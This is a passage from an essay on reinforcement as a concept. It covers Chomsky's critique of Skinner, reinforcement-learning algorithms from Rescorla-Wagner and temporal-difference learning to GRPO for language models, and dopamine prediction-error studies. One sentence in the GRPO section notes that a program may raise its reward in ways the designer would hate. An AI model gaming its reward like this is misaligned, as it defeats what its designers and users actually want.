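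Without a unit of behaviour, it is unclear what a reinforcer is supposed to make more frequent. Suppose a girl says "Pass the salt" on Monday and gets it. On Tuesday she says "Could I have the salt?" and on Wednesday "Pass the pepper". She repeated her response on Tuesday if the unit is whatever brings salt, but Wednesday's remark is much closer if the unit is a pattern of words. If we count all three remarks as requests, we are identifying the response by understanding what she meant. Most sentences are also new. Skinner's followers say that a new sentence resembles old ones, but Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, pointed out that they never specify the resemblance, and that the only known way to do so is with a grammar.

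The stimulus is no easier to identify. Skinner said that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky listed other things the person might have said, including "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted" and "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only name a different property as the stimulus for each remark, and he could not know which property until he heard the remark.

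Response strength is no more useful outside the laboratory, because Skinner judged it by loudness, speed and repetition as well as by frequency. He suggested that the owner of a prized painting will notice how energetically a guest exclaims "Beautiful!" Chomsky doubted that shrieking the word repeatedly was the best way to please the owner. He thought that murmuring it after a long silence, which is a very weak response by Skinner's measures, might work just as well.

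One group of experiments, which Chomsky mentions in a footnote, avoids all these problems. A person talks, and the experimenter says "good" or "right" after every plural noun. The person then uses more plural nouns, usually without noticing why. A 1958 survey covered several dozen such experiments, most of which worked. The experimenter chooses the unit and the consequence beforehand, so "good" reinforces plural nouns in the same sense that pellets reinforce pressing. Chomsky doubted that this reveals much about normal speech. The experiments do show that the laboratory concept can apply literally to speech, although the unit came from grammar and not from the theory of reinforcement.

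### Is an interpretation a hypothesis?

Skinner did not reply to the review. In a lecture quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled reading half a dozen pages, deciding that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopping. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had earlier worked with Meehl on latent learning, published a detailed reply in 1970. Palmer summarises the paper, quotes much of it, and finds it devastating.

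MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but denied that this made it wrong. He wrote that Chomsky seemed to think one set of natural laws applies in laboratories and another in the rest of the world. It is simpler to assume that a principle holds everywhere until someone finds that it doesn't. Skinner had similarly described his own work as interpreting a complicated subject with principles he had verified in simpler conditions, as astronomers do with most of what they study. Palmer adds that Newton's laws of motion also look obviously false outside the laboratory if one takes them literally.

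We can explain an event without experimenting on it, but we need to know what to measure. A doctor can attribute a death to arsenic after finding it in the body, and astronomers can measure where a planet is and predict where it will be next year. Nobody has said what to measure for the writer or the person at the dinner table. Speech may well obey the same laws as lever pressing, but "some consequence keeps this person talking" is not a testable hypothesis until someone says which consequence.

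MacCorquodale also objected that Chomsky had ignored Skinner's insistence on multiple causes. This is a fair criticism of some of the review. If many variables act at once, Skinner's account can allow for people who look at Dutch paintings and talk about wallpaper. But allowing multiple causes also makes his explanations harder to check, since a theorist who can appeal to several unmeasured causes can accommodate any remark.

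His third argument was that psychologists can predict behaviour without knowing how the brain works, as people do all the time. But people do this mostly by relying on what others want, believe and mean. I can predict that a guest who finds the soup bland will ask for the salt, even if I don't know how often the guest has been given salt after asking for it.

Chomsky answered MacCorquodale only in a 1973 footnote, which Palmer reprints in full. Chomsky wrote that he had been trying to show that Skinner's claims were plainly false if taken literally and otherwise empty, not to disprove them with data, and that MacCorquodale had merely shown how often one can find an empty reading. This is a good reply to the argument about untested hypotheses but a poor one to the cases in which Skinner meant something literal and testable.

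There are such cases. In 1971 Chomsky wrote that when Skinner calls a fascinating hobby reinforcing, he surely does not mean that we will do more of whatever leads to it, only that we enjoy it. Skinner wrote in a note, which Palmer quotes, "That is precisely what I did claim." He was justified, because if a keen gardener is allowed to garden only after washing the dishes, and then washes them more, gardening has reinforced dishwashing. Timberlake and Allison's rule specifies when this should happen.

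Palmer gives another example, in which someone tells a joke and everyone laughs. The person does not tell it again to the same people, so the laughter may seem to have reinforced nothing. Palmer says the effect will show when the person meets people who haven't heard the joke. This prediction is testable, because an experimenter could have some audiences laugh and others not, and then see who repeats the joke to strangers.

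But other examples are harder to explain this way. Skinner translated "You should read *David Copperfield*" as "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". Chomsky thought Skinner could only mean that you will enjoy it, and it is hard to see what else he could mean, since you might never read it again. Skinner also described persuasion as pointing to stimuli associated with good consequences. Chomsky replied that an argument would then be just as persuasive with its steps in a random order. A doctor who convinces a patient that smoking will kill him may change the patient's behaviour, but it also matters whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

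Palmer has a point about Chomsky's manner. Skinner had written that scientists confirm a statement by adding variables that increase its probability. Chomsky took this to imply that one could confirm a theory by training machine guns on a crowd and ordering everyone to shout it. But in Skinner's own discussion, the effect depends on things such as the listener's experience of how reliable the speakers are. Palmer also grants that the review made one valid point, that the technical terms of the animal laboratory might not apply to speech. He reasonably describes the two men as making opposite bets on whether human speech differs in kind from what other animals do, though making such a bet does not by itself explain anything.

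Chomsky had not softened his criticism by 2006, when he said in an interview with Virués-Ortega (2006), *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later*, that behaviour is only evidence for what one really wants to study, a person's capacities. Palmer objects that Skinner had spent his career showing that behaviour could be a subject in its own right. This is a disagreement about what to study, and settling it would not show whether Skinner's examples are empty or testable.

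Chomsky also said in the interview that the Brelands' work had refuted the theory and that the theory's usefulness for language was "precisely zero". Palmer has the stronger argument here. The Brelands and their colleague Robert Bailey went on using Skinner's methods commercially for nearly fifty years, and trained over 15,000 animals from more than 140 species. Therapists use similar methods to teach speech to children with autism or delayed development. In both animal training and therapy, as in the laboratory, someone chooses the response, supplies the consequence and can see whether it works. Their success doesn't show that other children learn to talk in the same way. Similarly, a physiotherapist can teach a stroke patient to walk again by rewarding gradual progress, but that tells us little about how babies learn to walk.

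### Purpose without a purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the law of effect on different grounds. Even if "is reinforced by" in *Verbal Behavior* often does mean "wants", that leaves open how anything made of cells comes to want things and to act sensibly to get them. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1975) argued that a fundamental task of psychology is to explain intelligence without assuming something already intelligent. If we explain a clever choice by a clever chooser inside the head, we still have to explain the chooser.

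Selection by consequences can avoid this. Thorndike's cat 12 ended up clawing the loop as if it knew what the loop was for. To explain its behaviour, we need only suppose that its early movements varied, one of them opened the door, and success made that movement more likely next time. Neither the cat nor anything inside it has to foresee the result. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes how Dennett generalised the idea. Dennett thinks all adaptive improvement must ultimately come from some process of generating variants and testing them. Natural selection does this over generations, and trial-and-error learning within a lifetime. Some animals can also try out actions in their heads and discard the bad ones before they move.

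Skinner paraphrased "I am looking for my glasses" in several ways, one of which was, roughly, that when I have behaved like this before, I have found my glasses and then stopped. Chomsky objected that someone may be looking for their glasses for the first time, and that the same rummaging could be a search for a watch. Dennett's approach can handle both objections. A person can think of possible places, imagine or check each one, and stop when something matches an inner standard of success. This standard makes it a search for glasses rather than a watch, but we can't find the standard by looking at the rummaging or at what followed it in the past. Dennett makes selection by consequences a plausible explanation of purpose by allowing inner trials and tests, and so he gives up Skinner's hope of explaining speech from the speaker's surroundings and history.

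Godfrey-Smith doubts that all learning fits Dennett's pattern. Pavlov's dogs learned that a metronome meant food just by registering that one event predicted the other, without having to try anything out. In the survey of invertebrates he relies on, this kind of learning has been found in many more groups than trial-and-error learning has. Experimenters have found it in a nematode worm with 302 neurons, but none has reported trial-and-error learning in any worm. He is cautious about these gaps in the evidence, because failures to find learning are harder to publish and the two kinds are hard to tell apart. An animal that repeats a rewarded act may have learned only that the act predicts food.

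Dennett could reply, correctly, that natural selection produced the ability to learn such connections, so learning them still depends ultimately on variation and testing. But this is equally compatible with Chomsky's view. Chomsky speculated that the human brain may have evolved so that a child works out the rules of whichever language it hears. In that case the variation and testing could have taken place long before the child was born, and the parents' reactions might matter very little. Dennett's argument gives us a reason to expect selection somewhere in the history of any purposeful behaviour, but not specifically in the few years when a child is learning to talk.

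## What did reinforcement learning keep from psychology, and what did it change?

By the time Dennett defended the law of effect in 1975, engineers had been building machines that learn from consequences for more than twenty years. The builder of such a machine cannot assume an intelligent chooser inside it without explaining how that chooser works, because someone has to make every part. The builder also has to decide what counts as success, which psychologists had been trying to discover.

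### From Minsky's maze machine to Klopf's neurons

*Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), a memoir by one of the field's founders, begins with a report that Alan Turing wrote in 1948. Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it would try something at random and record it provisionally. A pain stimulus would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent. This is close to Thorndike's law, except that Thorndike's connections strengthen gradually.

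In 1951 Marvin Minsky built a machine that learned its way through a maze. He called its components SNARCs, for "Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators". According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio programme, the machine barely worked because of a problem with timing. If a computer wins a chess game after 50 moves, it is hard to know which moves deserve the credit. Minsky discussed this "credit-assignment problem" in a 1961 paper. Richard Sutton's *Introduction* to a 1992 journal issue on reinforcement learning suggests that the same paper coined the term.

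Most researchers then turned to supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples labelled with the correct answer and adjusts itself to bring its own answers closer to the labels. Barto thinks many of them didn't notice that they had stopped studying trial-and-error learning. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff compared their program to a worker whose boss improves him by "trial and error experimentation", although the program was correcting errors against known answers. Thorndike's cats were not given the correct answer. A cat that stayed shut in the box learned that clawing the bars had failed, but not that it should have pulled the loop.

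Barto compares reward to a film's score on a review website. A director who gets 40% knows that the film did badly, but the score does not show what would have made it better. The director has to try something else and see how it scores. Whoever supplies the score doesn't need to know how to make a good film, so a program can learn from reward even when nobody can show it the right action.

The revival came from a theory of the brain developed by Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force. He proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that adjusts its connections by its own local law of effect. He also rejected the common view, which Hull had shared, that living things mainly seek equilibrium. Klopf thought that organisms try to maximise something and treat equilibrium as at most a means to it.

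Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that the Air Force hired him in 1977, through a project at the University of Massachusetts, to find out whether Klopf's theory was right. Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, soon joined him. After examining the theory, they dropped parts of it but kept the idea of a system that maximises the sum of its rewards over time. Their work on that idea won them the 2024 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

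### Learning from surprise

Sutton and Barto also took a formula from psychology. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then gave them the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he later showed them the light alone, they weren't afraid of it. The light had been followed by the shock every time it appeared with the noise, but the noise already predicted the shock, so the rats had nothing left to learn.

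Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule in 1972:

ΔV_A = α_A × β × (λ − V_total)

- ΔV_A is the change, after one trial, in the associative strength of stimulus A, meaning how strongly A leads the animal to expect the outcome;
- α_A depends on how noticeable A is;
- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome;
- λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, for example 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not;
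- V_total is the combined strength of all the stimuli present.

Suppose α_A × β is 0.3 for both the noise and the light. If both are new, each gains 0.3 on the first trial, and after many trials each has a strength of 0.5. If the noise already has a strength of 1, the difference in brackets is 1 − 1, or zero, and the light gains nothing.

The rule also implies, more strangely, that the noise and the light can get weaker while the experimenter is still reinforcing them, in Pavlov's sense of the word. If the experimenter trains them separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents them together, their total is 2. The difference is now 1 − 2, so each loses 0.3, although the shock still comes. Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this prediction was correct.

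Rawat also points out that the rule is mathematically identical to the one Widrow and Hoff published for their error-correcting machine twelve years earlier. It covers prediction but not the choice of an action. It also treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it cannot explain how Frolov's dog came to salivate at a black square that was only ever shown before a metronome.

### Predictions that do the work of rewards

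Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, divides a trial into steps. At each step it compares one prediction with the next:

δ_t = R_(t+1) + γV(S_(t+1)) − V(S_t)

V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + αδ_t

- S_t is the situation, or state, at step t, and S_(t+1) is the one after it;
- V(S_t) is the current estimate of the reward still to come from that state;
- R_(t+1) is the reward that arrives on the way to the next state;
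- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count;
- δ_t is the prediction error;
- α is the learning rate, and the arrow means that the new estimate replaces the old one.

If γ is 0, nothing beyond the next reward counts, and Rawat shows that the formula then reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's.

Suppose that for Frolov's dog the metronome has a value of 1, because of its history with food, and the black square has a value of 0, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. When the metronome follows the square, no food comes, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9, so the square's value rises to 0.09 from a prediction alone. When the metronome then ends without food, the error is −1, and the metronome's value drops to 0.9. If this continues, the square's value rises for a while and then falls, as happens in animals. This also helps explain why Pavlov found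 it so hard to add a third signal, since every trial without food weakens the signal from which the new one gains its value.

The rule made at least one prediction that nobody had tested. Suppose a rabbit has learned that a tone comes before a puff of air to its eye. If a light is then added at the same time as the tone, the rabbit should learn little about the light, as happened with Kamin's rats. But Sutton and Barto's model implied that if the light starts before the tone, the rabbit will learn about the light, and its response to the tone will weaken even though the puff follows the tone as reliably as ever. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this with rabbits in 1987 and found both effects. A theory that could fit any result would not have predicted this one. The model still leaves some room for adjustment, because researchers have to decide how an animal keeps track of time during a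 tone, and different assumptions produce quite different patterns of response.

Temporal-difference learning also helps with Minsky's problem of credit. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson wrote a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a penalty when the pole fell. One part, the actor, chose how to push the cart, and another, the critic, learned to predict the penalty. If a push made a fall more likely, the critic's prediction worsened at once, and the program could make that push less likely before the pole fell. The change in prediction gave the actor immediate feedback, as the click of the food dispenser does for a rat.

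Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had used a similar method, adjusting its score for each position to match the scores of positions later in the game. Samuel didn't mention animal learning, so engineers didn't simply take the method from psychologists, although Sutton and Barto did start from psychology.

### Agent, policy, return and value

The program that learns is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996). An agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes the second, receives 7 units of reinforcement and finds itself in state 15. There it takes the first action, receives −4 units and returns to state 65. It takes the second action again, but the same action in the same state can have different results, and this time it receives 5 units and moves to state 44.

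A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy keeps the connection between situation and action that was in Thorndike's law and that Skinner left out. A reward function r(s, a) gives the number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s, or the average if the number varies.

The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, with later ones discounted:

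G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + …

With γ at 0.9, the three rewards in the example add up to 7 − 3.6 + 4.05, or 7.45. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the average return an agent gets if it starts there and follows policy π. The V in the temporal-difference rule estimates this value. A state can have a high value even if it brings no immediate reward, as a good position in chess does.

The designer chooses both the rewards and how to add them up. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that has to choose one of three paths, each with fixed rewards. The first gives a reward soonest, and is best if only the next five steps count. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is best, with a total of 59.0 against 58.5 for the third. If only the long-run average matters, the third is best.

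Reinforcement learning doesn't require Hull's view that all learning needs reinforcement. Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to predict the results of their actions and plan. They can learn this model while every reward is zero and use it as soon as a reward appears, much as Blodgett's rats seem to have done with their maze.

### Who decides what the reward is?

Hull had to find out what reduces a drive, and Skinner had to test whether an event reinforced behaviour. The designer of a chess program can set the reward before the program plays a game, at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A separate part of the program, the update rule, determines how the policy changes in response to the reward. Rawat calls reward a "known, externally specified function" and contrasts it with utility, which economists have to estimate from people's choices.

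Postman's charge of circularity therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm. If someone says a chess program came to favour an opening because that opening led to reward, we can check the rewards in the log. The explanation could also be wrong, since the program might have favoured the opening before training, or a bug might have kept the rewards from reaching the update rule.

Reinforcement learning also eases the old problem that response strength was hidden. A simple learning program stores a number for each action, and anyone can read that number before the program acts.

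But reinforcement learning turned the law of effect from a claim about animals that might have been false into an instruction for a program, and an experiment can't refute an instruction. An experiment can show that a program with this instruction fails to learn chess, or that rabbits don't learn by this rule, but these are separate claims and each needs its own evidence.

Kaelbling and colleagues warned that their field differs from psychology in its "use of the word 'reinforcement'". In their example, the agent receives "a reinforcement of -4 units", which is meant to be bad for it. This would make no sense to Skinner, who defined a reinforcer as something that strengthens behaviour. (What his followers call negative reinforcement also strengthens behaviour, by taking away something unpleasant.) Skinner's reinforcers were also events that an observer could see, such as the arrival of a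 pellet, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is a number in a calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the environment sending this number to the agent, while a diagram in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the agent computing it by comparing its state with its goal.

### A reward of 1 that makes an action less likely

Even a positive reward need not reinforce. Suppose an agent has only two actions, A and B, and stores a preference for each, H_A and H_B. It turns these into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

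π(A) = e^(H_A) / (e^(H_A) + e^(H_B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If both preferences are 0, the agent chooses each action half the time. Suppose it chooses A and receives a reward R. A standard update rule, one of a family called policy-gradient methods, then changes the preferences as follows:

H_A ← H_A + α(R − b)(1 − π(A))

H_B ← H_B − α(R − b)π(B)

The learning rate is α, and b is a baseline, a number with which the rule compares the reward. Designers often use the average of past rewards. Take a learning rate of 0.4 and a reward of 1:

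| Baseline | Reward minus baseline | New H_A and H_B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.40 |

The agent did the same thing and got the same reward each time, but the reward strengthened the action, left it unchanged or weakened it, depending on the baseline. The middle row is similar to the case of Kamin's light, because the agent learns nothing from a reward that is just what it expected.

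A follower of Skinner could fairly object that a test of reinforcement takes many trials, not a single update. Over many trials the baseline matters much less, because a fixed baseline b cancels out on average. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1. Half the time the agent chooses A, and the gap between the preferences, H_A − H_B, changes by 0.4 × (1 − b). The other half, it chooses B, which gives a reward of r_B, and the gap changes by −0.4 × (r_B − b). The average change is 0.2 × (1 − r_B), which doesn't depend on b.

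So if B gives no reward, the gap grows by 0.2 on average and the agent chooses A more often. If B also gives a reward of 1, the gap doesn't change on average. If B gives a reward of 3, the gap shrinks by 0.4 on average and the agent chooses A less often, even though A earns a reward of 1 every time. The effect of A's reward therefore depends on what the agent could get by doing something else.

Something like Skinner's concept survives here. If A's reward is 0 instead of 1, and B's is still 3, the gap shrinks by 0.6 instead of 0.4. Raising A's reward from 0 to 1 therefore makes A more likely than it would otherwise have been, and in that sense the increase reinforces A. But the average update in this example depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a designer could add 5 to both without changing it. By contrast, an experimenter who gave a rat five extra pellets after every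 action could not expect the rat to behave as before.

### Marking answers against each other

Companies now train language models with rules of this kind. The model is the agent, and the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The policy gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Murphy covers rewards from human judgements, other AI models and automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

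Murphy's survey includes group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train R1, a model it released in January 2025. In GRPO, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

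Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. If two are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it. If six are correct, a correct answer is only 0.25 above the average. In its original form, GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 in both cases, to give 1.73 and 0.58. If all eight are correct, every answer is average, so the rewards have no effect even though each answer got the full mark.

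When a grader marks answers only right or wrong, a correct answer can never score below the group's average, but with finer marks a fairly good answer can. The mark alone therefore doesn't determine whether training reinforces an answer. If an essay gets 0.6, training makes it less likely when the group averages 0.8 and more likely when the group averages 0.4.

The reward in these cases is definite, but not necessarily good. Skinner learned something about rats when he found that food reinforced pressing, but a designer who types in a 1 learns nothing about what is worth doing. Evolution has tied reward in animals at least roughly to survival, while a program's reward is only a number the designer chose. It is unclear whether one number can express everything a designer wants, and a program may also raise that number in ways the designer would hate.

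Samuel had to make this choice in 1959. He had his program improve its advantage in pieces, because players who are ahead in pieces usually win. He had to know this about checkers to pick a sensible goal. If he had rewarded the program for losing pieces instead, the same method would have trained it towards losing them.

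## Has brain research found an independent measure of reward?

In 1950, Meehl rejected a physiological definition of a reinforcer because nobody could specify the bodily event it should refer to. Four years later, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in a rat's brain where a brief electric current acts as a reinforcer. If all reinforcers worked by exciting the same cells, a psychologist could tell whether an event was reinforcing by recording from those cells, without waiting for behaviour to change.

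### Rats that worked for a current

Olds discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reinforcer. He let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander in an open field, and pressed a button to give it a quarter of a second of current. The rat kept going back to where it had last received the current (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). He then tested the effect in a Skinner box, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) presented the stimulation as a new kind of reinforcer. Rats often choose the current over food and sex, according to *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997).

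The current met no bodily need, which is hard to reconcile with Hull's theory of drive reduction. A follower of Hull could reply that the current imitates whatever normally happens in the brain when a need is met. But then the brain event reinforces behaviour whether or not a need has been met.

In an early attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random, experimenters implanted 76 electrodes in rats. The rats stimulated themselves at 36 points and avoided stimulation at 11. The current had no effect on motivation at the other 29. The experimenters could sort the points only by watching what the rats did, which is Skinner's test applied to places in the brain. Still, a map made with some rats helps to predict where stimulation will reinforce behaviour in others.

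Some of the best places for self-stimulation lie along the pathways of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, by the economists Caplin and Dean, recounts how such findings led neuroscientists to think that dopamine converts all experiences into a common scale of reward. If so, researchers could measure reward by measuring dopamine, which would solve Meehl's problem.

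### Expected and unexpected juice

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys refuted this simple idea. In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. They compared three cases:

- **Unexpected reward.** Before the monkey had learned the task, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
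- **Predicted reward.** After several days of training, the neurons fired when the light came on and did not react to the juice.
- **Omitted reward.** When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

This is how a prediction error behaves. If a drop of juice is worth 1, the error is 1 − 0 when the juice is a surprise, 1 − 1 when the monkey fully expects it, and 0 − 1 when it fails to arrive. The burst at the light fits too, because the light signals that juice is coming and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. The temporal-difference formula gives all of these results, and it wasn't designed to fit these neurons. Engineers had been using it for years before anyone compared the two.

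The match isn't perfect, because new sights and sounds also produced the bursts for the first few presentations, even without any juice. As one would expect of a reward signal, puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce them.

### How the circularity can return

Calculating a prediction error requires a number for the reward. Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" among the things a brain would need in order to use their formula. They don't offer a physical definition of this value. They describe a reward by its effects on behaviour, such as making an animal approach and consume it, and note that its value changes with the animal's internal state. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, contrasts reward with the senses. A physicist can measure the wavelength of a light without observing how anyone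 responds to it, but the chemistry of juice does not determine how rewarding it is.

Defining reward as whatever dopamine neurons respond to would avoid any reference to behaviour, but it would also make "dopamine signals reward" true by definition. The claim would then explain nothing, like Postman's animal that does what it does because it does it. The definition also has the odd result that juice stops being a reward as soon as the monkey expects it. One could reply that the juice is still rewarding and the monkey's expectation has cancelled the neurons' response. But if nobody has measured either the reward or the expectation, a lack of response could mean that the monkey expected a large reward or that there was no reward at all.

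Most researchers avoid this by making assumptions. They treat reward as proportional to the amount of juice or money, use a learning formula to calculate how much the subject expects, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with the difference between the two. Caplin and Dean object that such a study tests the assumptions along with the theory. If the study fails, the theory may still be right and the learning formula wrong. Even if it succeeds, someone who thinks that dopamine signals surprise can redefine surprise to fit the results equally well.

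Even a good fit between brain activity and prediction errors may be weak evidence that the brain calculates them. Caplin and Dean simulated a published experiment and plotted the monetary reward on each trial beside the prediction errors calculated from two different learning rules. The three lines almost coincided, so a brain region whose activity merely tracked the money would have looked as if it were calculating prediction errors.

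### Testing for an error without measuring reward

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, proposed a remedy from their own field, economics. Economists can't observe utility either, but in 1938 Paul Samuelson asked what pattern people's choices would have to follow if they were maximising it. Caplin and Dean likewise asked what pattern dopamine would have to follow if it signalled a prediction error, whatever the rewards and expectations were.

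They imagined giving someone a lottery p, which pays out one of several prizes, and recording the dopamine released when the person learns that the prize is z. They wrote this amount as δ(z, p). The prediction-error theory holds if there are numbers r for the rewards of prizes and lotteries, and a function E, such that

δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p))

Here E must rise with the reward received, fall with the reward predicted, and take the same value whenever the two are equal. A lottery that is certain to pay z must have the same reward as z itself. Any signal of this kind has to obey three axioms:

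1. If prize z releases more dopamine than prize w when both come from lottery p, it also does so when both come from any other lottery q.
2. If prize z releases more dopamine when it comes from p than when it comes from q, so does every other prize that both lotteries can pay.
3. All prizes release the same amount when the person was certain to get them.

When there are only two prizes, the converse also holds, so any signal that obeys the axioms can be written as a prediction error. None of the axioms refers to how rewarding a prize is.

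Suppose the prizes are winning $5 and losing $5. The table shows three signals that a brain region might carry. Here, reward is the money won or lost, the prediction is the lottery's average payout, and surprise is 1 minus the probability of the outcome.

| Signal | Win at 25% chance of winning | Lose at 25% | Win at 75% | Lose at 75% | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |
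| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward alone | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

The prediction error satisfies all three axioms. Surprise violates the first because winning gives the larger signal in one lottery and losing gives it in the other. It also violates the second. Reward alone violates the third.

### Which brain regions passed

The group tested the axioms with these two prizes and five lotteries, in which the chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Dean describes the design in *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers dropped two who moved too much in the scanner. Participants started with $100 and won or lost real money over two scanning sessions of 128 trials each. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in the nucleus accumbens, a region rich in dopamine. Activity there satisfied the axioms, although it may have combined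 two signals with different timing.

In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (2010), Rutledge, Dean and colleagues found that the striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex passed the test. The anterior insula failed, and its activity looked more like a response to how salient an outcome was, whether good or bad. No choice of numbers for reward and expectation could make the insula's activity fit a prediction error, so this version of the theory can be wrong about a brain region.

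Passing the test is less decisive than failing it, because the third axiom requires two quantities to be equal, and with noisy data a researcher can report only that no difference was found. Blood oxygen is also not the same thing as dopamine. Hart, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic Dopamine Release in the Rat Nucleus Accumbens Symmetrically Encodes a Reward*, dealt with this second problem by measuring dopamine release directly in rats. One lever usually gave four food pellets and sometimes one, and another usually gave one and sometimes four. In other sessions each lever always gave the same number. Dopamine release behaved as a prediction error should, and it fell after a smaller reward than expected on the same scale as it rose after a larger one.

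The axioms avoid circularity by making a weaker claim about reward. Caplin and Dean define reward "only in relation to dopamine", as whatever numbers make the theory fit. In *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, Caplin (2010) asks whether these numbers are rewards in the usual sense of the word, and leaves the question open.

Leaving it open makes sense because the axioms don't distinguish reward from punishment. If we reverse every sign in the table's first row, so that the region becomes most active after an unexpected loss, all three axioms still hold, but losing $5 now counts as more rewarding than winning it. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) uses the same three axioms to look for prediction errors in people's bodily responses as they learn to fear something. Caplin could call the rewards his group recovered from the nucleus accumbens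 "sensible" only because everyone already knew that people would rather win money than lose it.

### Wanting and liking

Meehl had rejected pleasure as a definition partly because rats cannot report it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a partial substitute for such reports in rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that usually receive most of it. These rats would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar.

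Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine makes an animal want something and has little to do with whether the animal likes it. This makes it hard to find a single measure of reward. Lip-licking is an independent measure in the sense that an experimenter can record it before any learning takes place. But it would have been a poor guide to what these rats would work for, so it cannot identify reinforcers by itself. Dopamine may be a better guide to what a rat will work for, but a dopamine recording doesn't show that the rat enjoys what it is working for.

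### What does dopamine signal?

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the prediction-error hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Part of the controversy is that dopamine seems to have several functions. Berke, in *What does dopamine mean?*, cites evidence that dopamine also signals how worthwhile it is to act and promotes movement, even within fractions of a second, so rapid changes in dopamine can't all be signals for learning about reward.

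Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account more directly in 2022. In that account, an animal learns forwards, from a cue to the reward it can expect. They proposed that it instead learns backwards, working out when a reward arrives which events tend to come before it. Dopamine, in their model, signals that something may have a cause worth learning about. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that in this model the memory of earlier events lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

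Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards. The extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward more when they came without warning than when a second cue signalled them. A forward-looking learner should behave this way, because unsignalled rewards teach it to expect reward even without the first cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly alike, so that the second cue protects what they learned about the first. This is reasonable, but it needs separate evidence that the animals treated the cues this way.

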